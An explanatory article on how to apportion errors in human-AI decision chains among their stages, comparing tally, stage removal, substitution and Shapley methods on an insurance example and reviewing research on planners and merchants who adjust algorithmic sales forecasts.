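# How to divide the error of a human and AI decision between its stages

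## What it means to divide an error between stages

Many decisions are now made in stages. An artificial intelligence (AI) system reads a scan, a loan file or a sales history and makes a recommendation, a person accepts or changes it, and that person or someone else acts on the result. When the outcome is wrong, the people who run the process usually want to know how much each stage contributed, so they can decide whether to replace the software, retrain the staff or compensate someone. Several methods quantify these contributions, but they can give very different answers for the same set of decisions, mostly because they compare the actual process with different alternatives.

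A stage is one step of such a decision chain that receives an input, may change it, and passes it on. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave engineers a standard way to divide the chain into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each function to any degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, and can share one function between a machine and a person. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) describes a case where everything a person knows about an event comes through the automated system. That person formally makes the decision but has no independent information to help them catch a mistake made while acquiring or analysing information.

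Measuring error requires a reference answer to compare against, such as actual sales, an expert panel's diagnosis or a later outcome. If the reference answer is unreliable, so is every division of the error based on it.

### One chain, 1,000 cases

Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to help decide 1,000 claims. For each claim, the AI acquires and analyses the information and recommends paying or refusing. A human reviewer sees the recommendation and the file, then decides. The payment office acts on the decision without changing it. A later audit supplies the reference answer for every claim. The numbers are invented.

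The AI is wrong on 100 claims. The reviewer corrects 60 of these and passes the other 40. The reviewer also wrongly overrides the AI (departs from its recommendation) on 45 of the 900 claims where the AI is right (5%). The chain therefore ends with 85 wrong decisions.

| | Reviewer follows the AI | Reviewer overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (900 claims) | 855 right | 45 wrong |
| AI wrong (100 claims) | 40 wrong | 60 right |

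*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) bases its analysis on these same four cells. The AI's accuracy is the sum of the cells in which it was right, here 90%. Final accuracy is the sum of the cells in which the final decision was right, here 91.5%. Over-reliance means following AI advice more often than would give the best results, and under-reliance means following it less often. This reviewer makes both kinds of mistake, on different claims, but the reviewer and AI together are still more accurate than the AI alone because the 60 useful overrides outnumber the 45 harmful ones.

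The table is simple because each claim has only two possible decisions, so overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision. But a doctor choosing among several diagnoses can reject a wrong one and replace it with another wrong one, and it is not obvious which stage that error belongs to.

### Four answers from the same data

The simplest method is to count the errors that began at each stage. Of the 85 errors, the AI made 40, which the reviewer passed on, and the reviewer introduced the other 45, so the split is 47% to 53%. This count needs only a log of recommendations, decisions and reference answers. But it attributes the 40 entirely to the AI, although the reviewer could have stopped them, and it gives the reviewer no credit for the 60 corrections.

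Stage removal measures a stage's contribution by comparing the chain with and without it. Without the reviewer, the AI's recommendations would go straight to the payment office and produce 100 errors. With the reviewer there are 85, so the reviewer prevented 15 errors and has no share of the error on this measure. Removing the AI is harder because the data do not show how the reviewer would have decided without a recommendation, so the insurer would have to run a separate trial. If that trial showed 150 errors, the AI would have prevented 65. Both stages would then count as improvements, and the measure would assign the remaining 85 errors to neither.

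Stage substitution replaces a stage's output with the correct one and counts how many final errors disappear. A perfect reviewer would remove all 85 errors. A perfect AI would give 1,000 right recommendations, but a reviewer who still overrides 5% of right advice would turn 50 of them into errors, for a reduction of 35. The two reductions add up to 120, although there were only 85 errors to remove.

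Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, studied several agents who act together and fall short of the best result they could have reached. They scored each agent by how much the group would gain if that agent behaved as well as possible and the others did not change. They showed that, in general, scores from this method can add up to more than the whole shortfall.

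The Shapley value avoids the double counting. It comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1951 as a way to share out what a group earns together. It divides a total between contributors by averaging what each adds over every order in which they could be added. Here, "adding" a stage means making it perfect. Write S(AI) for the number of errors that disappear when only the AI becomes perfect, S(reviewer) for the number when only the reviewer does, and S(both) for the number when both do. With two stages there are two orders, and the formula is short:

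AI's share = ½ × [S(AI) + S(both) − S(reviewer)]

Reviewer's share = ½ × [S(reviewer) + S(both) − S(AI)]

Improving the AI first removes 35 errors, and improving the reviewer then removes the remaining 50. Improving the reviewer first removes all 85, so improving the AI afterward removes none. Averaged over the two orders, the AI's share is (35 + 0) / 2 = 17.5 errors and the reviewer's is (50 + 85) / 2 = 67.5, which add up to 85.

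| Method | AI | Reviewer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tally | 40 errors | 45 errors | 85 |
| Stage removal | unknown | 15 errors saved | none |
| Stage substitution | 35 errors | 85 errors | 120 |
| Shapley value | 17.5 errors | 67.5 errors | 85 |

An insurer could cite the last row to defend the AI, or the second row to defend the reviewer, without misreporting the data.

### Why the answers differ

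Much of the difference comes from the baseline a stage is compared with. On the same claims, the same reviewer reduces errors by 15 compared with having no reviewer, and accounts for 85 errors compared with a reviewer who never errs. The first figure is the one needed to decide whether to keep paying for review. Deciding where to spend a training budget requires something closer to the second, though even that is a ceiling, since no training produces a perfect reviewer. A more realistic baseline might be a colleague who corrects 80 of the 100 wrong recommendations and overrides only 2% of the right ones. That colleague would leave 38 errors, so the actual reviewer's shortfall would be 47.

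Most of the remaining difficulty comes from the 40 errors that passed through both stages. Each required the AI to be wrong and the reviewer to let the mistake through. The tally assigns them to the AI, substitution counts them against both, and the Shapley value splits the overlap in half. The overlap is 35 rather than 40 because, of the 100 claims that a perfect AI would newly get right, the reviewer would wrongly override five. The equal split comes from a fairness condition, not from the data. This condition, called symmetry, is that contributors who add equally in every combination should receive equal shares. Triantafyllou and colleagues restate a known theorem that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies symmetry and two further conditions: the shares add up to the total, and each share depends only on what the contributor adds and never falls when those additions grow.

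These conditions are reasonable, but a manager would probably also want a person who does the job better not to receive more blame. Suppose the reviewer becomes more suspicious of the AI, corrects 90 of its 100 errors, and wrongly overrides 8% of its right recommendations. The errors fall from 85 to 82. With a perfect AI, this reviewer would make 80 errors, so the Shapley shares become 1 for the AI and 81 for the reviewer. The reviewer's share has gone up by 13.5 even though the reviewer has improved the result. Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated grid in which one agent moved a figure and a second agent could override the moves. The second agent did not receive its lowest Shapley score when it acted on an accurate picture of the first. Triantafyllou and colleagues also proved that no rule can satisfy symmetry, make the shares add up to the total, give zero blame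 to agents who make no difference, and guarantee that better performance never brings more blame.

The stages of a real pipeline can also interact in the opposite direction. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) applied stage substitution to a system that captioned photographs. The first component listed the objects and activities in the picture, the second composed possible sentences from the list without seeing the picture, and the third chose the best sentence. Paid online workers corrected one component's output, the researchers fed the correction back into the running system, and other workers judged the final captions. On 1,000 images, the original system produced satisfactory captions 57.8% of the time. Correcting the first component alone raised this to 68.0%, the second alone to 59.3%, and the third alone to 73.6%. Correcting all three raised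 it to 86.9%.

The separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, slightly less than the joint gain of 29.1, though noise in the ratings could explain the difference. When workers corrected only the activity words in the first component's list, satisfaction dropped slightly, to 57.1%. The sentence-writing component could not always make sensible captions from the better words. Later stages can adapt to an early stage's errors, so the early stage's measured contribution to error can be negative. The results also contradicted the designers' expectation that the first component would offer the most improvement. The method is harder to apply to a chain with human stages, because we can't assume that giving a reviewer a perfect recommendation leaves the rest of the review unchanged.

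### Whether the reviewer would stay the same

The result in the example depends heavily on that assumption. The figure of 35 for a perfect AI assumes that the reviewer still overrides 5% of right advice when all the advice is right. If the reviewer instead notices the improvement and stops overriding, a perfect AI prevents all 85 errors, and the Shapley value gives each stage 42.5. The AI's share more than doubles because of a different guess about an unobserved reviewer, with no change to the 1,000 recorded decisions.

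People are likely to change their behavior when the AI changes. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people quickly over-relied on good automation and under-relied on poor automation. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave a random subset of the recruiters AI recommendations of varying quality. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's copy of the abstract, recruiters with the better AI assessed the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. The recruiters with the worse AI spent more time and effort on each résumé and were less likely to select the AI's candidate automatically. Experienced recruiters drove the difference. If that result holds elsewhere, a calculation that assumes a better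 AI but an unchanged reviewer can be wrong even about whether errors rise or fall.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models how this could happen without carelessness. A worker checks AI drafts, and each extra minute of checking is less likely to find a defect. The worker knows the AI's true error rate and weighs checking time against the harm from a defect that slips through. Below a threshold error rate, checking is not worth the time. Above it, the worker lets defects through at exactly the threshold rate, whatever the AI's error rate. If the model applied to the reviewer who passed on 40 errors in 1,000 claims, the threshold would be 4%. If the AI's errors then fell from 100 to 50, the reviewer would save time by checking less, but would correct only 10 errors and still pass on 40. The model assumes that repairs never introduce mistakes, so it does not cover the other 45.

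A reviewer who trusts an AI's work too much misses more errors. In an experiment, Lijo had one AI model review briefs that another had drafted, each with nine figures from company filings. When given the drafter's true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When told the rate was a tenth of that, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. No people took part, so the result is better evidence for the logic of the theoretical model than for what a human claims reviewer would do. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on supervising AI output in high-risk fields, raises a separate concern about human inspectors. It cites earlier research on visual search showing that people miss rare targets disproportionately often, and concludes that verifying very accurate output can take more effort as errors become scarcer.

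A stage substitution is therefore a prediction about a chain that nobody has run. The tally and the count of 15 saved errors don't require such a prediction, at least where the AI would have made the same recommendations without a reviewer.

### Many errors and one error

The reviewer's Shapley share is 79% of the total. This figure describes the chain over many claims, under one baseline and one assumption about behaviour. It would be a mistake to tell a claimant whose valid claim the insurer refused that the reviewer was 79% of the cause, because that is not true of any of the 85 errors. In 45 of them, the AI was right and only the reviewer went wrong. In the other 40, both went wrong, and a better decision by the reviewer would have prevented the error. A correct recommendation from the AI would also have prevented it, unless the reviewer had then overridden it.

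Douer and Meyer distinguish prospective causal responsibility, which is a person's expected average contribution over future events, from retrospective causal responsibility, which concerns one known event. The average helps someone design a system. Assessing a single event requires a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened in the same case had one thing been different. Researchers have built formal models of such statements, for example in simulated intensive care.

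Aggregate data may not even reveal how often a stage helped. A trial that sent half the claims through the reviewer and half straight to payment would show the net reduction of about 15 errors per 1,000 claims. A reviewer who corrected 15 errors and introduced none would produce the same result as one who corrected 60 and introduced 45. The log of individual recommendations would distinguish the two. Lijo ran into this problem when reanalysing a randomised study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Developers did each of 246 software tasks either with or without AI tools. They were slower on average with the tools, by 19% or 24% depending on the averaging method, but the data showed only that the tools helped on between 3% and 82% of the tasks.

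### Causal contribution, responsibility and liability

All the figures so far measure causal contribution, which is how much a stage changed the outcome or its probability. They don't measure fault. Responsibility means being answerable for an outcome, and it depends on duty, knowledge and control as well as causal contribution. Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished for a harm. For example, the insurer may owe money on a wrongly refused claim whichever stage went wrong.

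The example shows how much causal contribution and responsibility can differ. If the insurer allowed the reviewer twenty seconds per claim and hid the underlying file, the 85 errors and the Shapley shares could stay the same, but much of the responsibility would move to whoever designed the job. Douer and Meyer describe people who have a duty but lack the authority or practical control to fulfil it, and warn that the law may hold them fully responsible for harm they contributed very little to.

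Writers on AI failures have begun to consider duty from the start of their analysis. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI systems that write software, separates a component that merely passed on a faulty input from one that had both the information and the responsibility to reject it. A checker that could have caught a fault is not responsible for missing it if nobody assigned it to look for that fault. In the insurance example, the second stage is responsible for passing on the 40 errors that went through both stages only if it had both the information and the duty to reject them, which a count of errors cannot show. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) adapts the hospital tradition of reviewing deaths and complications to clinical AI. It asks reviewers to trace where risk entered and spread along the whole pathway and to assign a correction at that level, an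 approach it calls "blame-free but not accountability-free".

*AUDITA* (2026) goes further and judges an AI agent by duty, breach and causation together. On failures in a team of AI agents solving school mathematics problems, its verdicts came closer to the reference assignment of responsibility than Shapley values did, with an average error of 0.170 against 0.223. The reference assignment already took duties into account, which put Shapley values at a disadvantage because they ignore duties. *AUDITA* does bring out the case of honest error, where an agent follows every duty and reasons consistently but still contributes causally to the failure by producing a wrong answer.

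People who judge responsibility informally do not assign it by causal share either. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies in which about 1,800 participants considered a harmful mistake by a two-member team processing bank loans. The human's partner was either another person or an AI, and the scenario did not indicate which member had erred. On a 100-point scale, participants assigned the human between 7 and 14 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI, even when they had to imagine being that human. The researchers attribute the effect to a belief that the AI had less autonomy. The evidence against the human was the same in both versions, so the extra points cannot reflect a larger causal contribution.

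Courts can also divide fault between parties in percentages. These look much like Shapley shares, but they are legal judgments, so a party that did much to cause the harm may owe nothing if it breached no duty.

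## Planners and merchants who change a computer's forecast

The insurance decisions were either right or wrong, but a change to a sales forecast moves it some distance towards or away from actual sales. Retailers and manufacturers make thousands of these forecasts every week or month. Software projects past sales forward, a demand planner reviews the result and may raise or lower it, and a buyer or another program turns the final figure into an order. The software's original forecast stays on file, and later sales serve as the reference answer. Researchers can therefore measure how much error the planner added or removed without guessing what the computer would have recommended.

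### Forecast value added

The usual method is forecast value added, which applies stage removal one step at a time. *FVA* (Gilliland, 2013) defines it as the change in a forecast performance measure that a company can attribute to one step or participant. Gilliland was then a product marketing manager at SAS, which sells forecasting software. To calculate it, a company subtracts the error after a step from the error before it, so a positive result means the step helped.

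The sequence starts with a naïve forecast, which usually assumes that the next period's sales will equal the last period's. This costs almost nothing to produce, and Gilliland compares it to the placebo in a drug trial. Most companies measure error as the mean absolute percentage error: the size of each miss as a percentage of actual sales, averaged over all forecasts. Gilliland gives this illustration:

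| Step | Average error | Value added over naïve forecast | Value added over software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naïve forecast | 50% | | |
| Software's forecast | 40% | 10 points | |
| Planner's final forecast | 42% | 8 points | −2 points |

A company that compared only its final forecast with the naïve one would see a gain of 8 points and might credit the whole process. The last column shows that the planner lost 2 of the 10 points the software had gained. Making the table requires one record per product and period, containing the three forecasts and actual sales, so weekly forecasts for 100 products over 52 weeks produce 5,200 records.

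Gilliland describes an analysis at Newell Rubbermaid, a maker of household goods, in which the software gained an average of 5 points over the naïve forecast and human overrides lost 2. For many individual products, however, the software did considerably worse than the naïve forecast.

### One order, step by step

Suppose the software forecasts sales of 600 units, a planner raises this to 650, and a buyer orders 700. Actual sales are 580. The two forecasts and the sales figure come from *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), but the order is invented.

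| Step | Units | Error | Added error | Squared error | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 600 | 20 | | 400 | |
| Planner | 650 | 70 | 50 | 4,900 | 4,500 |
| Buyer | 700 | 120 | 50 | 14,400 | 9,500 |

The planner and the buyer added the same error in units, but the buyer added more than twice as much squared error, because squaring gives large errors more weight and the buyer started from a figure that was already 70 too high. If the buyer's 50 units had come first, the two squared figures would swap. A Shapley value would average the two orders and assign 7,000 to each. Their shares of the blame therefore depend on the error measure and, with squared errors, also on who acted first.

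Statisticians often prefer squared errors because they split neatly into parts. Let the error be the forecast minus sales, so that a positive error means the forecast was too high. The new error is the old error plus the adjustment, and squaring both sides gives:

new error² = old error² + adjustment² + 2 × old error × adjustment

For the planner's change:

4,900 = 400 + 2,500 + 2,000

The 400 is the squared error of the computer's forecast before the planner changed it. The 2,500 is the square of the change and is positive whether the planner raises or cuts the forecast. The 2,000 is positive because the planner raised a forecast that was already too high. If the planner had cut the forecast by 50 instead, the last term would have been −2,000 and the new squared error 900. The cut would have been in the right direction but so large that the squared error still rose above 400. Any cut smaller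 than 40 units would have reduced the error, because the forecast was 20 units too high.

The same formula gives the condition for adjustments to help on average. Across many forecasts, the average change in squared error is the average squared adjustment plus twice the average product of old error and adjustment. It is negative only if:

average of (old error × adjustment) < −½ × average of (adjustment²)

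So a planner needs to do more than move forecasts in the right direction slightly more often than the wrong one. If the adjustments are unrelated to the software's errors, and the software is not systematically high or low, the average product of adjustment and error is zero. The planner then raises the mean squared error by the average squared adjustment. A planner with real information can also make the forecasts worse by overreacting to it. The best factor by which to multiply every adjustment is the average product, with its sign reversed, divided by the average squared adjustment. If this factor is below 0.75, halving all the adjustments would beat leaving them alone.

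These calculations assume that the forecast did not affect sales. That is reasonable here, since the company had 700 units and sold 580. But suppose the planner had cut the forecast to 550 and the buyer had ordered exactly that, with no other stock. The company would have sold only 550 units, and its records would show no error for the planner and an error of 50 for the software, although 30 units of demand went unmet.

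### Sixty thousand forecasts at four companies

Fildes and Goodwin studied four British-based companies: a pharmaceutical subsidiary, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. They collected more than 60,000 forecasts, interviewed the forecasters and sat in on review meetings. They reported that people adjusted an average of 75% of forecasts, but this cannot be a share of all the forecasts. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), a working paper on the same companies, reports that planners changed between 61% and 92% of forecasts at the manufacturers but only 8% to 14% at the retailer. Because the retailer supplied most of the data, the pooled share was 19% of 66,068.

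Some of these changes had little to do with information about demand. The retailer's four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week and could examine only a few. The pharmaceutical company held 17 review meetings a month. A consultant told the researchers that people in such meetings tend to change more of the early forecasts, then accept the later ones as they tire.

The working paper gives the average percentage error for the forecasts that planners changed, after trimming extreme values:

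| Forecasts changed | Naïve | Software | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised (4,013) | 39.8% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered (3,392) | 41.4% | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Retailer, raised (3,049) | 27.6% | 32.1% | 64.9% |
| Retailer, lowered (2,409) | 24.5% | 40.9% | 28.5% |

At the manufacturers, raising a forecast increased the error by 10.5 points on average, and lowering one reduced it by 20.3. The net effect was the 3.6-point improvement that Fildes and Goodwin report. They add that banning upward changes would have raised the improvement to more than 20 points, but that figure appears to be an average over the downward changes alone. Averaged over all the forecasts that the manufacturers' planners changed, the improvement would be about 9 points.

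Part of the gap between the results of raising and lowering forecasts comes from the error measure. A forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100% of sales, while one that is too high can miss by any percentage. Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas (2010), in *Measuring the Accuracy of Judgmental Adjustments to SKU-level Demand Forecasts*, generally advise against using the usual percentage measures to judge such changes, partly because very low sales distort them. When Fildes and colleagues used the median error instead of the mean, the manufacturers' upward changes looked helpful, reducing the error from 20.2% to 17.6%. In the mean, a few very bad increases had outweighed many modest improvements.

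Counting changes in the wrong direction avoids this problem, and the difference is smaller but remains. At the manufacturers, 34% of upward changes and 28% of downward changes went the wrong way. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to optimism about promotions and price cuts. A third of the changes made in the month after a wrong-direction change were also in the wrong direction, which counts against another explanation they considered, that planners had expected the right effect a month too early.

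Larger changes were more reliable. Among the manufacturers' upward changes, 74% of the larger half went in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller half. For downward changes, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that making a large change takes courage, so planners do it only when they have good evidence. The peer-reviewed version of the study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), reports that smaller changes often damaged accuracy.

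The working paper found no benefit from forbidding small changes when it tested the idea on data held back from the main analysis. Cancelling the smaller half of the manufacturers' downward changes would have raised the average error from 29.8% to 36.0%, because many of them were small steps in the right direction. Halving every change helped with upward changes, which were often too large, but increased the average error for downward changes, which were often already too small.

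A planner can get a high value-added score by correcting errors that better software would not have made. When the retailer's planners lowered forecasts, they improved on the software by 12.4 points, but the naïve forecast would have been 4 points better still. Fildes and colleagues found that none of the companies had tuned its forecasting methods to get the best results.

### A forecast that was really a stock level

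The table shows that the retailer's upward changes doubled the average error, and that 83% of them were too large or in the wrong direction. The researchers found that the planners, who were experienced, were often estimating a level that demand would rarely exceed, rather than predicting expected sales, so that the shops would not run out. If the software forecast 500 units, they might enter 550 because that would cover all but the most extreme demand.

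The median errors fit this explanation. Before the planners raised them, the software's forecasts for these products had a median error of zero. Afterwards the median forecast was 39% too high, as one would expect if the planners had added a safety margin to forecasts that needed no correction.

Someone choosing a stock level should usually aim above expected sales, because running out often costs more than having goods left over. If each missing unit costs the company four times as much as each unsold unit, and unsold goods have to be cleared each period, the cheapest stock level is the one that demand stays within 80% of the time. The general rule is:

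target probability = cost of a missing unit ÷ (cost of a missing unit + cost of an unsold unit)

This changes how to judge the order of 700 units in the worked example. The order was 120 too high as a forecast of sales, but it might have been correct as a stock level meant to cover demand 80% of the time, since a stock level that high usually leaves some units unsold. One week is not enough to tell, so the company would have to check over many weeks whether demand exceeded its stock about 20% of the time.

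When stages pursue different targets, they can also create an error that doesn't come from any one stage alone. Suppose the planner adds 50 units as a safety margin and passes on 650 under the label "forecast". The buyer reads this as expected sales and adds another 50 units for safety. Each calculation is sensible, but the company has paid for two margins. Stage removal would show that taking out either margin reduces the excess, but not that the ambiguous label caused the error. Fildes and Goodwin warn of this danger at the retailer, where other managers could easily have mistaken the planners' figures for expected demand.

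The explanation does not show that the planners were good at setting stock levels. They had never decided what risk of running out was acceptable, and had not checked whether their changes led to too much or too little stock. They had also told the researchers that accuracy was a goal. The poor accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence against the planners' judgment, but they show that the company had not defined the task. Fildes and Goodwin recommend forecasting the most likely demand first, then adjusting separately for the costs of over- and under-stocking. A company that recorded both numbers could also assess each one against its own target.

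### Later data and forecasts from AI

The four-company study covers few organisations, and their software was far from the best available. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies using one set of methods. Human changes typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products, though this varied between datasets. Upward changes were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward changes typically helped, particularly when they were large. There was only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked, and they seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or less informative cues. A statistical correction for the planners' habitual biases improved the final forecasts, so their changes had some value once corrected.

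More accurate software leaves planners fewer errors to correct. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examined how planners at a large European retailer changed an AI system's forecasts. The data contained 30 million forecasts for 2019, each for one product in one store on one day. Planners commonly made large increases, which were often inaccurate. Large cuts were rarer but generally more accurate. On average, the planners did not improve accuracy. Price, freshness and discounts, which plausibly affect demand, were among the main factors in their changes.

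Planners may also react differently to a system because it is labelled "AI". *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) summarises two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based one. With both kinds of system, people lowered forecasts that tended to be too high and raised those that tended to be too low. But they made larger corrections after poor performance when the system was an AI, even when the two systems performed equally well. The researchers think people expect more of AI and are more disappointed when it fails. The laboratory experiments are better evidence that the label has an effect, because the retailer changed the forecasting model as well as the label.

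The same study found that planners made smaller changes as the algorithm improved. As with the insurance reviewer, an estimate of the gain from a better algorithm has to account for these smaller changes and for any overreaction to its remaining mistakes.

### Two experiments that measured profit

Forecast accuracy matters to a retailer mainly because it affects what the retailer stocks and earns. Profit is harder to attribute than accuracy, because a company can compare two forecasts with the same week's sales but can't both keep a product in a shop and remove it. Two field experiments at spare-parts sellers dealt with this by letting people intervene in only some cases. The experiments reached opposite results.

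Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, studied a retailer of replacement car parts whose software recommended which products to remove from which stores. Merchants could overrule the software and keep the products. The main analysis covered 4,397 products that the software had marked for removal from at least 30 stores. For each product, the retailer randomly chose 15% of the stores to follow the software and let the merchant decide for the other 85%. The study therefore compared stores handling the same product, so the results can't be due to merchants picking better or worse products to keep.

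The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They raised profit for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. The overall loss is less certain than the benefit for growing products. When the researchers assumed that holding stock cost 30% of a product's cost instead of 20%, the estimated loss shrank by about a third and was significant only at the 10% level, while the benefit for growing products remained clearly significant.

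In the later experiment, merchants intervened at an earlier stage. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports on an experiment at a spare-parts retail chain whose algorithm used a demand forecast to set inventory. The algorithm used its own forecast for one group of products, while merchants could change the forecast for the other group before the algorithm used it. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, and the two groups had similar margins, stock and supplier size beforehand. The merchants' changes increased profit by 4.92% on average.

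The web appendix applies the squared-error formula to the merchants' changes after separating out any constant shift up or down. The changes had a variance of 2,361, which on its own would have made the forecasts worse. Their covariance with the algorithm's errors was −2,065. That is well beyond the required threshold of minus half of 2,361, or about −1,181, so the changes helped:

2,361 − 2 × 2,065 ≈ −1,768

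The average shift was only 0.32 units, so the merchants did much more than correct an algorithm that was always too high or too low. Their changes were also nearly the right size. Multiplying every change by about 0.87 would have been best, but would have increased the reduction only from 1,768 to about 1,806.

Kesavan and colleagues ranked products by their profit in the previous year. Merchants' changes significantly increased profit in the top three tenths of products and reduced it in three of the lower tenths. The top fifth accounted for 97% of the total benefit, so a retailer could have kept nearly all of the gain while leaving the other four fifths to the algorithm.

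Merchants' changes did not always affect accuracy and profit in the same way. For growing products, which made up only 3% of the range, the changes cut the average squared error, scaled by the number of stores, from 5.98 to 2.35. For established products, the error was almost the same with or without the changes. Merchants added more profit on products from large suppliers than on those from small suppliers, although they did not measurably improve forecast accuracy for either. A value-added table based on accuracy would not have shown this profit.

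### Does it matter where people intervene?

The two results suggest that people do better when they correct an algorithm's forecast than when they overrule its final decision. A plausible reason is that a merchant may know that a garage chain is about to start using a new part but be bad at weighing the part's expected sales against the cost of stocking it in hundreds of stores. Changing the forecast lets the algorithm use that knowledge and do the weighing. A merchant who overrules the final decision has to do both the forecasting and the weighing, the combination that caused trouble for the retail planners in the four-company study.

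*In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, a 2021 George Mason University article on the first experiment, proposed a similar division of work. Buyers would choose which products to stock, and the algorithm would use their choices to allocate stock to stores. This would still use the buyers' private information while simplifying their decisions.

But the two experiments differed in more than the point of intervention. The first covered only products that the software wanted to remove, which probably included many declining products and few promising ones, and merchants could only choose to keep them. The second covered a much wider range, and merchants could move a forecast either up or down. In both experiments, merchants helped most with growing products, which have little sales history for an algorithm to learn from. The difference in products could therefore account for much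 of the reversal. Settling the question would require an experiment that randomly assigned the same merchants to change either the forecast or the final decision for similar products.

Other evidence does not clearly favour earlier intervention. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* used a laboratory experiment and a field study to compare ways of combining human judgment with algorithms. One let people adjust the algorithm's output, and another used their judgment as an input to the model. It found both less accurate than a method in which the algorithm repeatedly learned how much weight to give the person's judgment. That method's advantage may have come from measuring how useful the judgment was, which a company could do whether people contribute before or after the model makes its forecast.

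### Insight or luck

In *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added*, Doherty (2024) objects that the method does not show whether a planner improved a forecast through insight or luck. If a marketing manager raises a forecast for apples because of a new slogan and sales rise, the manager gets credit in the table, even though sales may have risen for another reason. Doherty concludes that there are "only lucky/unlucky tweaks" and argues for automated forecasting without regular human changes. Doherty is head of communication at Lokad, which sells supply-chain optimisation software, so the company has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Gilliland's employer also had an interest in companies analysing their forecasts.

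Gilliland's answer, in a 2010 book that Doherty quotes, is to collect results for long enough to be reasonably sure that they are not due to chance. Suppose a planner has no useful information and each change has an even chance of improving the forecast. The planner would still improve at least 9 out of 12 forecasts about 7% of the time. In a company with 50 such planners, three or four would probably have a record that good. The probability of achieving the same success rate by luck over 120 independent forecasts is less than one in a million. The forecasts must be independent because one unexpected heatwave can make a planner right about 100 cold drinks at once.

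Long samples therefore answer part of the objection. The squared-error formula strengthens that answer, because changes unrelated to the software's errors make unbiased forecasts worse on average. A planner who reliably reduces squared error over a long period must be responding to something connected with the software's mistakes, so Doherty is wrong to suggest that such a record could be just luck.

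However, the connection need not come from insight into demand. A planner might cut every forecast by 5% because the software always runs 5% too high. The improvement would be real and lasting, but a small change to the software would make the planner's work unnecessary. The breakdown in the spare-parts experiment is evidence against this explanation, since the merchants' constant shift was tiny and their useful changes varied from product to product. Even so, some of those changes may have reflected patterns in the sales history that a better algorithm would have found.

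The 2025 reanalysis gives Doherty's scepticism some support. Doherty quotes a 2023 draft in which the researchers found that planners' decisions depended on the current software forecast, the previous error and the previous adjustment. Planners tended to follow one adjustment with another in the same direction. These are poor reasons to change a forecast, and planners who rely on them will sometimes be right by chance.

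Random assignment mainly adds evidence about actions and their consequences. It shows what the company would have earned without the overrides, which sales records cannot show when only one of the two decisions took effect. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used a particularly direct design to study prices. Managers proposed changes to algorithmic prices, and the experiments varied whether those changes took effect. The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries. Because the researchers knew which changes the managers wanted, including those that were not made, they could compare proposed changes that took effect with proposed changes that did not.

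Randomisation also addresses another of Doherty's complaints, that a more accurate forecast may not earn the company more money. Kesavan and colleagues' experiment confirmed that accuracy and profit can diverge, but it also showed that merchants raised profit compared with full automation, which is direct evidence against removing people from every forecasting process. Doherty's evidence for automation includes a forecasting competition based on Walmart sales, in which all 50 of the best methods used machine learning. The competition shows that machine learning can forecast well from past data, but not whether a merchant with fresh information can improve the result.

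Neither a long record nor a randomised experiment shows that a planner's stated reason was correct. In the apple example, an experiment could show that the marketing manager's changes increase profit on average without showing whether the slogan sold any apples. This may not matter to a company deciding whether to keep the review step. It matters more when a manager wants to praise or discipline someone for a particular forecast, because sales can turn out well or badly whether or not the decision was sound.

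Managers who use the scores in this way may also change what they are measuring. Doherty warns that departments could start altering forecasts just to appear useful. Gilliland describes the opposite effect at Tempur-Pedic, a mattress company where salespeople had been required to adjust every forecast. When a manager instead challenged them to beat "the nerd in the corner", meaning the computer, they made fewer frivolous changes. The difference may be that these salespeople could leave a forecast alone without looking idle.

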